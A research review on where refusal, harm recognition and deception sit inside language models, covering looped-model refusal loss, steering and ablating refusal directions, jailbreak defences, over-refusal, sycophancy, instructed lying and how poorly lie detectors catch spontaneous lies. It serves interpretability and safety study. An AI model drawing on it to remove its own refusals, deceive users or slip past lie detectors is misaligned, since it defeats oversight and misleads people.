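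For a fourth measure, which needed no generated text, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to a fixed complying sentence and a fixed refusal. When the number of loops was cut from four to one, the share of harmful prompts on which the complying sentence was more probable rose from 0.405 to 0.770, while the share for harmless prompts rose from 0.760 to 0.780. The paper reports the difference between these changes, an interaction contrast, as 0.303 (95% interval 0.214 to 0.391), although the printed shares give 0.345. A larger model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, showed no effect on this measure, although its refusal gap fell from 0.834 to 0.463.

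Cutting an ordinary transformer short doesn't produce the same pattern. Cut to a quarter of its layers, Qwen3-1.7B solved no maths problems, and the scoring counted nearly all its output as refusal, whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. A fairer comparison is to remove only 2 of its 28 layers, which left the model with 63% of its maths ability and 89% of its refusal gap. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop kept 40% of its maths ability and 16% of its refusal gap. Its loss of refusal is therefore not just a general effect of reducing a model's computation.

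Ouro also has a built-in rule for stopping early, and the number of loops it uses is the closest thing here to a reaction time. At the setting that stopped earliest, harmfulness made almost no difference to that number, with Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaging 2.439 loops on harmful prompts and 2.397 on harmless ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion across loops

Reducing the number of loops from four to one lowers d′ (sensitivity) from 2.83 to 0.44 and raises c (the criterion) from 0.27 to 0.72. Since both change, loop count doesn't selectively affect either one. There were few prompts at one loop, but the standard errors, about 0.2 for d′ and 0.1 for c, are too small to explain either change.

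The change in c is harder to interpret than the change in d′, because the formula measures the criterion from the midpoint between the harmful and harmless curves, and that midpoint can move. Measured from the centre of the harmless curve instead, the criterion falls from 1.68 at four loops to 0.94 at one, because the model refuses more harmless requests at one loop. Results also differ between models. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, d′ falls from 2.85 to 1.36 and c rises from 0.22 to 0.43. In Ouro-1.4B, which lacks the extra reasoning training, d′ falls from 2.25 to 0.68, but c is −0.09 at both one and four loops. Testing only those two loop counts would suggest that loop count affects sensitivity alone, but c reaches 0.23 at two loops.

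This d′ describes the refusals, so it reflects both how well the model recognises harm and how reliably it acts on it. The probe gives a way to separate these. If the probe's scores follow two bell curves with equal spread, then:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 loops | 1 loop |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of the probe | 3.11 | 2.60 |
| d′ of the refusals | 2.83 | 0.44 |

At full depth, the refusals distinguish harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the probe does. At one loop, most of that information is still present but hardly affects the reply. Recognition gets somewhat worse, since the probe's d′ falls by about a sixth, a drop that is hard to see in the AUCs because both are near their ceiling. But the refusals' d′ falls by 85%, so running fewer loops mainly damages whatever turns recognition into refusal.

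The recognition process may not have finished after one loop, even if a probe scores well at that point. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports almost perfect separation of harmful and benign prompts at every layer tested, but removing the refusal direction at one early layer had only about one-seventieth of the largest effect.

### A missing stage or a premature readout

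There are two possible explanations for the lost refusals. The shortened model may be missing a stage, if the later loops carry out a separate process that turns registered harm into refusal. Or the readout may be premature, if that process starts in the first loop, as in a cascade, but its result isn't yet in a form that the output matrix can use.

Azizi and colleagues favour something between the two, and describe the refusal direction after one loop as not yet settled. Its cosine similarity with the direction at full depth was only 0.486 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, but already 0.842 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which loses the least refusal.

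They also added the refusal direction at one loop, which on Ouro-1.4B-Thinking raised refusals of harmful prompts from 0.320 to 0.910 and of harmless ones from 0.490 to 0.690. The refusal gap rose from −0.170 to 0.220, while a random direction of the same length left it at −0.050. (The starting rates differ from the earlier table, which covers only coherent replies.) Adding the same vector to every prompt should shift the criterion without changing d′, but d′ rose from −0.44 to 0.84. The early state must already have contained some difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which began to affect the reply once the added vector brought the state near the threshold. This favours a premature readout. On the other two models, though, adding the vector raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts about equally.

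Training provides another clue. Azizi and colleagues gave Ouro-1.4B extra safety training, in one version always at the last loop and in another at a randomly chosen loop. These are the results when the trained models ran a single loop:

| Training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Refusal gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.664 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.68 |
| Last loop only | 0.983 | 0.865 | 0.118 | 1.02 |
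| Random loop | 0.984 | 0.585 | 0.399 | 1.93 |

One loop is evidently enough for fairly selective refusal if training asks for it. But the training may have built a faster process, so this doesn't tell us what the original model was doing after one loop. (The table is also a warning about scales, because training on the last loop lowered the refusal gap and raised d′.)

A tuned lens could help to decide between the explanations. Researchers could train it on ordinary text without refusals to translate the one-loop state into the final state, then apply it to harmful prompts. If refusals returned, the first loop would already have computed what refusal requires. If they didn't, refusal would be more likely to need a stage that is missing after one loop, although the lens might just be too crude.

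### Refusal and moral judgement

Refusal might depend on the same process a model uses to judge whether an action is right or wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B by ablating the refusal direction, which is the first half of a selective-influence test. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements changed by only two percentage points.

For the other half, Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements. The patches were limited to the leading directions of a set that represents moral content. The table gives the share of the full patch's effect that each limited patch reproduced:

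| Moral directions patched | Effect on judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding more moral content kept changing moral judgement, but refusal stopped changing after three directions. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement draws on much more.

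This is close to mutual selective influence, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the overall difference between the two effects ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo also rarely refuses, so there was little refusal to change.

Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently. Patching moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while a harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Ablating Llama's refusal direction lowered the accuracy of its moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random ablations left it at about 75%. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. Refusal and moral judgement may therefore be separately modifiable in one model but not in another, so findings from a single model may not apply to chat assistants as a group.

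### Coupling the two directions

If harm recognition and refusal are separate, a developer might want to tie them together so that an attack can't suppress one without the other. Chua and colleagues tried to do this by fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions are similar in the middle layers and almost at right angles in the late ones, so the researchers trained the late layers. For each harmful prompt, the training penalised low activity along either direction:

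penalty = max(0, m − harm activity) + max(0, m − refusal activity)

The constant m is the level each activity has to reach. A similar penalty applied to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because the model often detected harm while writing a harmful answer even when it had not detected it in the prompt. The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell by a factor of 4.67.

This is a useful defence, but it isn't a clean test of whether a link between the processes was missing. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which would reduce jailbreaks even without a link. And the penalty is a sum of two terms, so training can reduce it by strengthening each activity independently. After training, DAN and PAIR prompts did activate both directions, but we would expect that with or without a link. To test for a link, one could add only the harm direction to harmless requests,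 before and after the training, and see whether refusal rises more steeply afterwards.

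## Finding the depth at which refusal is settled

If recognising harm and refusing are separate processes, we can ask at which layer the refusal process finishes. Published answers differ, even for a single model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and studies of it point to layers 1–6 together with layer 31, to layers 8–11, to somewhere before layer 16, and to layers 25–30.

Some of these studies looked for information that could lead to a refusal, some for the components that turn this information into a refusal, and some for the words of the refusal itself. Here, a decision counts as settled by a given layer if changing how much harm the model registers, from that layer onwards, no longer changes whether it refuses. Few of the studies measured when the decision is settled in this sense.

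### What the first layers already contain

Almost anything that distinguishes two sets of prompts is readable at the first layer, because their words differ. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, tested Qwen3.5-VL-27B, which has 64 layers, on 108 messages, each in three forms. The model refused some forms more often than others. A simple classifier could tell the forms apart at every layer, including the first, with at most one mistake in 324 prompts. Refusal became readable much later, as the researchers found by calculating a direction at each layer from refused and answered prompts and testing it on held-out prompts. The AUC first passed 0.95 at layer 31 and was at least 0.996 from layer 50 to layer 55.

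Even then, the activations didn't yet control the reply. In a separate test on selected cases, Xu and colleagues replaced the activations at the last two prompt positions with those from a form that the model refused, and measured how much of the difference in the first token's logits this removed. The median was 3% or less up to layer 24, 13% at layer 33 and 87% at layer 51, and hardly rose between layers 51 and 60. At layer 31, the direction may have tracked something that merely accompanies refusal, such as how offensive the topic was.

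Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) had a similar problem with Llama-3.1-8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They studied over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless task because the text looks dangerous, for example when asked to translate an alarming sentence. From layer 1, a probe distinguished over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly. The two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so the researchers suspect the probe was detecting surface differences.

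Probes can score well even when there is nothing to find. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) reports that probes for politically sensitive topics reached 100% accuracy, but so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. On a topic category left out of training, the probes trained on correct labels still scored 91% to 100%, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

Information in early layers can influence refusal before the model has settled on refusing. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* looked for features at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, that affect the refusal direction at layer 15. One prompt asked how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, which the model normally answers. Adding a feature for infectious disease at layer 5 made it refuse and warn about a dangerous pathogen. The researchers chose layer 5 arbitrarily and used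 three prompts they had written to be close to the border of refusal. The model hadn't settled on refusing any of them by layer 5, since it answered all three without intervention.

### A gate and its amplifiers

Frank searched for the attention heads that turn a detected topic into a refusal. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, Frank paired each of 120 politically sensitive questions about China with a similar question about another country. In one pair, the questions are what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. For Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, Frank paired harmful requests with benign ones.

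Frank had the model begin an answer to each control question, measured how much less likely that answer became after the sensitive question, and used this difference as a proxy for refusal. When Frank ranked heads by their direct contribution to the refusal logits, the most important candidate came 292nd out of 1,152. Frank also weakened the detection signal inside individual heads, which gave a shortlist of ten. Those in layers 22 and 23 had the largest effects. Frank then swapped each head's activations between paired prompts. A head in layer 17 stood out because swapping its activations had an effect in both directions. Removing this head also reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank checked.

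The proposed sequence in Qwen3-8B is therefore detection at layers 15–16, a gate head at layer 17 and amplifier heads at layers 22–23. Under the logit lens, refusal words first appeared at layer 24. Frank ran the same full analysis on the other two models:

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the gate head | 17 of 36 (47%) | 13 of 32 (41%) | 13 of 26 (50%) |
| Share of the gap removed by inserting the head's control activation | 1.13% | 3.37% | 8.45% |
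| Share of the gap produced by inserting its sensitive activation | 0.34% | 3.31% | 1.34% |
| Later heads that contributed less without it | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

(Frank's own table puts the Phi-4-mini head at 33% of the model's depth, but this seems to be a slip.)

The second row is a noising effect and the third is a denoising effect, so the difference between them is an interaction contrast. In Phi-4-mini the contrast is almost zero, so the head adds about the same amount whatever the rest of the prompt contributes. In Gemma-2-2B, the head matters mainly when the rest of the harmful prompt is present. The two heads may not have the same function, though both are labeled "gate".

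The evidence for an ordered chain is reasonable. In a check on 20 pairs of prompts, removing the Qwen gate weakened later heads by 10.5%, while removing ten random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. But the gap doesn't measure only refusal. An answer about Berlin is unlikely to follow a question about Tiananmen Square even if the model answers both questions frankly, so a head that only carries the topic could also pass the swapping test. By an automated count, Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions, and 8 of those 9 were about Tiananmen.

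The effect on actual replies was small. Human raters found that Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests normally and 32 without its gate head. Refusals fell substantially only when Frank intervened on a larger group of heads across several layers. In Gemma-2-2B, a broad intervention changed only one refusal in 30. Frank therefore describes the gate as a trigger within a distributed process, which seems right.

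Frank only screened nine other models, without testing whether later heads depend on the candidate head: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GLM-Z1-9B, Phi-4, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In seven of them, the selected head was in the last quarter of the layers, far from the midpoint where the full analyses found the gates. The results were also unstable. In Llama-3.3-70B, one method's candidate was in layer 77 and another's was in layer 26. In Llama-3.2-3B, the candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120. The screens shouldn't count as evidence of where those models settle refusal.

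### Harm in the middle, refusal at the end

Kompella and Mahajan give two depths for Sarvam-30B, their 19-layer multilingual model. They found the first by adding the harm direction at every generated token in a sweep across layers. The share of wrongly answered requests that turned into refusals fell from 80% at layer 10 to 47% at layer 12, which they interpret to mean that the model commits to refusing or answering there.

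The drop has other possible explanations. The experiment used the same steering strength at every layer, but activations usually grow with depth, so the added vector probably became relatively weaker. A change at layer 14 also has fewer layers left in which to take effect. To rule these explanations out, we would need a second direction that still produced refusals when added late. The experiment did test the refusal direction, but it worked in at most one case out of five.

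The second depth is the last layer, where the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. Gradient-based attribution scored the feed-forward part of layer 18 at +9.5 for refusal and its attention at −8.9, with every other layer near zero. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the final layer also contributed most strongly to refusal.

Some of this late activity may produce the wording of the refusal. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most feed-forward layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. For each language, the researchers identified the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. The overlap between English and the Indian languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, peaked at 0.43 at layer 11 and fell to 0.03, about chance level, at layer 18. A probe for the language of the prompt showed the reverse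 pattern, scoring 99.6% at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. We would expect this if the model represents harm in a form shared across languages and then produces words in a particular language. But some of the late activity may do more than produce wording, because experts related to the category of harm still overlapped about three times as much as chance at layer 18.

### Four answers for Llama-3.1-8B

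Maskey and colleagues describe over-refusal in three phases. In the early layers, a probe can already identify the task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. In the middle layers, the activations form clusters by task, most clearly at layer 12. Over-refused prompts lie inside the cluster for their task, close to the prompts that the model answers. In the late layers, attention heads commit the model to refusing, and no single head controls the outcome.

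The evidence for the last phase comes from patching. The researchers took one head's output from a prompt that the model answered and inserted it while the model processed a prompt that it refused. The most effective heads were in layers 29 and 30, and each changed only 3 of 49 over-refusals. None of the 15 reported heads changed any of the ten refusals of harmful requests. Steering the whole residual stream at layer 30 had a much larger effect, reducing over-refusals from 55% to about 18%.

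This method tends to favour late layers. The researchers patched only the last token of the prompt, so later heads could undo an early patch by attending to the other tokens. The low success rates support the claim that commitment is distributed, but redundant heads would also produce them.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) seem to contradict this account in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They scored the output channels of the feed-forward networks and kept the top 20%, which were concentrated in layers 1–6 and layer 31, with few in between. They conclude that refusal depends on forming representations and committing to an output, and that the middle of the network is largely uninvolved.

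However, their comparison began after the choice between refusing and answering. They took one harmful prompt, followed it with the opening of either a refusal or a compliant answer, and looked for the channels that most affected the next token. Both texts contained the same request, so the comparison cancelled out anything the model had computed about the request's harmfulness before the opening, including the output of any harm detector in the middle layers. The early layers had different words to process and the last layer had a different next word to produce, which could explain both peaks.

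The two studies therefore mostly measure different things. Maskey and colleagues examined attention heads at the end of the prompt and looked mainly at mistaken refusals. Kasliwal and colleagues examined feed-forward channels while the model continued an opening they had supplied. Both results can be correct, but the second doesn't support the claim that the middle layers play no part in deciding whether to refuse.

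Kasliwal and colleagues trained the model to refuse more by editing only the selected channels, then repeated the training with the lowest-scoring channels as a control. Averaged over five categories of harmful request, refusals rose from 26% to 65% with the selected channels and to 45% with the lowest-scoring ones. The selected channels are clearly better places to edit, but the model also learned to refuse more through the channels ranked last, so the ranking doesn't show where refusal has to happen.

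Transplanting weights gives a third answer. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took two pairs of matching models. In each pair, only one model had extra safety training. They copied some of that model's weights into its counterpart and counted refusals on prompts where the originals had behaved differently. Copying feed-forward weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention weights. When they added feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, choosing the best remaining block each time, they chose layers 8–11 first in all six searches.

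This conflicts more directly with Kasliwal and colleagues' result, because both studies concern feed-forward weights in a Llama-3.1-8B model. In the Llama pair, copying all the weights of the last five layers transferred no refusals. But a transplant can reveal only what safety training changed, so if both models could already write an apology, copying the layers that write it would transfer nothing. The blocks' effects were also not additive. In five of the six searches, adding another block sometimes reduced refusals, so a block's importance depends on which others have already been added.

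Reblitz-Richardson patched activations at a range of layers and found that refusal was settled before layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 16 or later in OLMo-3-7B. Both models have 32 layers.

Most of these results fit an account in which safety training changes layers 8–11 of Llama-3.1-8B, refusal is settled soon after those layers, and the last layers mainly express it. No single experiment has tested the whole sequence, and over-refusals may be settled in later layers than other refusals.

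### When the words appear

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. At layer 18, the refusal words "sorry", "cannot", "can't" and "don't" never ranked first. At layer 22, "sorry" ranked first in 14 of the 17 replies, and "cannot" or a similar word later in the reply ranked first in 10. The paper cautions that this doesn't identify the point of decision. All 17 replies began "I'm sorry, but I", so by the time the model reached "cannot", it had already written most of a refusal.

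*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* examined what features represent at different depths of Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model. Among the features most active on harmful prompts, those at layer 9 were mostly about procedures, such as step-by-step guides, while those at layer 31 were about apologies, regret and safety warnings. Intervening on the layer 31 features shifted some refusals from the first person ("I cannot provide instructions") to an impersonal warning ("This is a dangerous request").

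Wording can also change while the decision stays the same. Adding a harmful-content direction at layer 20 on questions about the model's own instructions raised the rate of words about danger and harm from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions gave 1.1 to 2.2, and the model still refused more than 80% of the time. Part of the increase came from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which the word list included. The result shows that the middle layers influence wording, so a change in wording doesn't by itself identify a late process.

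### The depths side by side

The percentages below are layer numbers divided by the number of layers, so a last layer numbered from zero comes out slightly below 100%.

| Study | Model (layers) | Method | What counted as refusal | Depth reported | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Qwen3-8B (36) | Swapping and removing heads | The control answer becoming less likely | Detection 15–16 (42–44%), gate 17 (47%), amplifiers 22–23 (61–64%) | Random heads |
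| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B (19) | Steering and attribution | Replies labelled by a model; refusal logits | Steering weakens after 11 (58%); writing at 18 (95%) | Random direction, benign prompts |
| Maskey and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Clustering and patching heads | Replies labelled by a model | Task clusters 12 (38%); heads 25–30 (78–94%) | Refusals of harmful requests |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Attribution to feed-forward channels | Refusal openings supplied by the researchers | 1–6 (3–19%) and 31 (97%) | Editing the lowest-scoring channels |
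| Zong and colleagues | Two pairs (28 and 32) | Transplanting weights | Explicit refusals, checked by hand | 8–11 (29–39% and 25–34%) | Attention weights, other blocks |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-VL-27B (64) | Classifiers and patching | Observed refusals; first-token logits | Readable from 31 (48%); patching levels off from 51 (80%) | Held-out prompts |
| *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* | Gemma-2-2B (26) | Gradients and steering | Replies; strength of the refusal direction | Concepts at 5 (19%), refusal direction at 15 (58%) | Random features |
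| *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Logit lens | Rank of refusal words | Between 18 and 22 (64–79%) | None; descriptive only |
| *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* | Gemma-2-9B (42) | Intervening on features | Word counts and labelled replies | Wording features at 31 (74%) | Random features and directions |

Separating these events resolves much of the disagreement. Signals that predict or influence refusal tend to become strong about 40% to 60% of the way through a model, and refusal words usually start to rank highest after about the two-thirds point. But this pattern comes from a handful of models and measures, and we don't know whether stages keep the same relative depth as models grow. In the four pairs of smaller and larger models that Frank screened, the candidate head was always relatively deeper in the larger one.

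### Tests that would tell the stages apart

A researcher could show that a layer contains information about harm by training a probe on harmful and harmless prompts with closely matched wording, then testing it on a kind of harm missing from the training set. A probe that relied on surface differences should fail that test. Showing that the model uses the information would also require changing it at that layer and seeing whether refusals change.

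Testing whether the decision is settled takes two directions, one for harm and one for refusal. The researcher adds each to harmless requests at different layers, as the same fraction of the activations' length, and only while the model processes the prompt. Repeating the change at every generated token, as Kompella and Mahajan did, would give the model a new chance to decide each time. These invented refusal rates show what a settled decision would look like:

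| Layer | Harm direction added | Refusal direction added | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 20% | 4% |
| 14 | 65% | 70% | 5% |
| 22 | 8% | 75% | 5% |

At layer 22, adding the harm direction no longer affects whether the model refuses, but adding the refusal direction can still cause a refusal, so the model settles the decision somewhere between layers 14 and 22. If the refusal direction had also stopped working, the test would show only that interventions at layer 22 come too late to have any effect. If the effect of the harm direction declined gradually across layers, that would suggest that the model settles the decision in a cascade of steps, or at different depths for different prompts, and reporting a single layer would be misleading.

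For models that reason before answering, the researcher should repeat the test at several points in the written reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson found that the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B could lead the model into or out of a refusal, so no layer in the first pass can determine the final decision.

To find where the model chooses the wording of a refusal, we could independently vary whether it refuses and how the refusal begins. Half the system prompts would tell the model to begin any refusal with "Declined", and the other half with "Not possible". The difference between refusing and answering should be the same under both instructions at a layer that carries the decision, but should depend on the instruction at a layer where the model chooses the words. That dependence would appear as an interaction between refusing and the instruction. If a direction that supposedly carries the decision stops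 predicting refusals when the opening words change, it was tracking those words.

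## Locating deception and goal-directed choices

A model can lie in a single word or after pages of reasoning, and the two cases need different experiments. If it answers "True" or "False" at once, we can look for the layers where the lie forms. If it reasons first, every layer runs hundreds of times before the lie appears, so it makes more sense to look for the sentence in its reasoning where it decides to lie.

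### Crossing truth with an instruction to lie

For one-word answers, the basic design crosses the truth of a statement with an instruction. A model that follows both instructions answers like this:

| | Told to be honest | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | "True" | "False" |
| False statement | "False" | "True" |

The model has to determine whether the statement is true, choose whether to report or misstate it, and produce the corresponding answer. The truth of the statement should change the result of the first step, while the instruction should affect only the second. A third factor could target the last step, for example by having the letter A stand for "true" in half the prompts and "false" in the other half.

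If we score answers by the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False", the effects of a statement's truth and the instruction to be honest or lie can't add at the output. Suppose the score is 3 when the model answers "True" and −3 when it answers "False". The interaction contrast is then 3 − (−3) − (−3) + 3 = 12. Any model that lies on request must combine the two factors, so this interaction isn't evidence about stages. The contrast also falls to zero if we use the logit for the correct answer minus the logit for the incorrect one, because the scores are then 3 in both honest cells and −3 in both lying cells. The depth at which the interaction appears is more informative than whether it appears at all.

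Testing separate modifiability requires factors that change how well or how readily each process runs. For example, the familiarity of the facts should affect knowledge, and the strength of the incentive to lie should affect the choice, so an experiment could vary both. None of the next three studies crosses these two factors.

### A direction that seems to rotate

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) used the truth-by-instruction design on small Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. For each instruction and layer, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a factuality direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the honest and lying directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. Their cosine similarity began to fall at about layer 9 of 32, and they were nearly opposite in the late layers. The researchers infer that the model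 first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction.

The difference between the two directions is an interaction contrast for whole activation vectors, so these results put the first interaction at about layer 9. But the model may not have transformed its record of the fact at all. Let t be the part of the activations that records the truth, and let a be a part at right angles to t that prepares the word "True". The factuality direction is t + a when the model is honest and t − a when it lies, because true statements then lead to "False". So:

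cosine = (|t|² − |a|²) / (|t|² + |a|²)

The cosine is 1 before the model starts to prepare a word, 0 when a is as long as t, and −0.8 when a is three times as long as t, so it can fall this far even if t doesn't change. Varying which letter stands for "true" would help, because a would then average out. If the cosine still fell, the rotation would involve more than wording.

The rotation isn't specific to deception either. It also occurred when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view. Yang and colleagues measured rotation as the largest drop in cosine between a layer in the first half of the model and one in the second half, and compared it with the drop after they shuffled the true and false labels:

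| Task | Average rotation (0 to 2) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on request | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Another person's point of view | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.16 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. The researchers included hallucination as a control that should show no rotation, but its rotation was statistically significant and sycophancy's was not. Another problem is that the user's opinion was always wrong in the sycophancy prompts. Every false statement came with a user who called it true, so the direction may have tracked the user's words.

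The model sometimes failed to lie when told to. In these cases, its activations resembled those of successful lies along the direction that distinguished the instruction to lie from the instruction to be honest. They resembled those of honest answers along a second direction, which distinguished successful lies from failed ones. This suggests that registering the instruction and carrying it out are different processes, although the second direction might instead reflect whether the answer is correct, since honest answers and failed lies both are.

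To find the components responsible, Yang and colleagues took the average outputs of attention heads from lying runs and inserted them into honest runs. A handful of heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, produced most of the shift towards lying and also increased the rotation. The same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. The researchers conclude that the lie and the rotation share a cause, but don't claim that one produces the other.

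### Removing the ability to lie on request

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, reached similar layers of the same Llama model by a different route. They gave it prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" With the logit lens, they saw candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the template tokens between the question and the answer. They then removed parts of the computation and scored the replies from convincing lie to truth, averaging over 200 examples:

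| Part removed | Layers where removal most reduced lying |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward outputs at the template tokens | 1–15 |
| Attention from the template tokens to the subject ("Australia") | About 10 |
| Attention from the template tokens to the instruction ("lie") | 11–12 |
| Attention outputs at the last token | About 13 |

These results don't establish that the model fetches the subject, then the instruction, and then combines them. Each of the first three tests removed five neighbouring layers at a time, and the windows for the subject and the instruction overlap almost entirely, so we can't tell which the model fetches first.

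The researchers also searched for the heads whose removal most reduced lying. Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads lowered the rate of false answers to about the rate at which the model makes honest mistakes. Steering layers 10 to 15 towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Honesty steering of the same strength lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 61.3% to 59.7%.

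These heads may simply carry the word "lie" to the template tokens. Removing them would then leave the model with an ordinary question, which it would answer truthfully. Huan and colleagues report that the template tokens don't play the same role when the model tells the truth, but this doesn't settle the question, because a model would answer truthfully with or without an instruction. A better control would be another instruction that changes the answer, such as "Name the second-largest city instead". If removing the same 12 heads also stopped the model from following that instruction, the heads would be involved in following instructions rather than in lying.

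### Knowing that the user is wrong

Sycophancy can lead a model to misstate the truth without being told to. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) tested whether models that agree with mistaken users have detected the mistake. In 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between correct and mistaken user opinions, then ranked them again using true and false statements without a user's opinion. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. For Gemma-2-2B, rankings based on unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, overlapped much less.

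Pandey calls the second ranking "factual lying", although it compares true and false statements rather than lies and honest answers. Pandey also tested lying on request in seven models, and in most of them the overlap with sycophancy was smaller (25% to 74%). Path patching gave stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, the effects of individual connections between heads correlated at 0.97 or more across the three tasks.

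The most interesting result comes from silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B:

| | Intact | Shared heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with mistaken users | 28% | 81% |
| Judged statements correctly | 69% | 70% |

This is half of a test for selective influence, because the intervention changed deference but not accuracy. Accuracy also barely changed in Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% before and after the intervention, which is uninformative if half the statements were true, because guessing would also score 50%.

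Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. But silencing the heads did not reduce accuracy, so they probably do not hold the only record of the error. More likely, they pass the record to whatever determines whether the model contradicts the user, and the model can judge an isolated statement by another route. It would also help to know how often the model agrees with users who are right. If silencing the heads raises that rate too, it may have lowered the model's threshold for agreeing. If only agreement with mistaken users rises, the model has become worse at distinguishing them from users who are right.

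The heads are also harder to isolate in large models. At 70 billion parameters, replacing their outputs with averages did not show that they were necessary, and Pandey attributes this result to redundancy. But removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream still raised agreement by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B.

Pandey also trained two models to be less sycophantic. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on sycophancy detected false statements about as well after this training as before. Its AUC changed by less than 0.026, within the ±0.05 limits Pandey had set in advance. Few studies of language models set such limits before claiming that something stayed the same. The result supports the view that training can change whether a model defers without changing how it registers errors.

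### Whether instructed lies resemble deception

When a user tells a model to lie, the user has already chosen to lie. The model still has to represent the truth and produce a falsehood, but it doesn't have to decide whether to mislead anyone. Studies of instructed lying may therefore show how a model does these two things but miss how it decides to deceive, which matters most for safety.

Lie detectors often work much better on instructed lies than on spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies and 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous ones. At the threshold used in practice, the detector caught 9% of the spontaneous lies of an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those of a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper notes that the missed lies were subtle, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from spontaneity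 and how much from subtlety.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that truth probes transferred well between most kinds of statement but failed on sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on every kind performed well. There is therefore a direction common to all of them, but a probe trained on one kind may not find it. Pandey's sycophancy probes did transfer to false statements, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in a fourth. The design of the training data also affects what a probe detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers sometimes describe a probe as a deception detector when they have only trained it to detect lies.

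Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model lies without being asked to. In one scenario, it plays a Volkswagen salesperson and tells a customer that a rigged emissions test was an accident. A classifier of activation paths separated three groups: honest answers under an honest prompt, lies, and honest answers despite a reason to lie. It scored 90% on the instructed setting it was trained on and 68% on the role-play setting, where chance is 33%. Some of what it learned therefore applies to role-play, though the role-play prompt still strongly encourages the model to lie.

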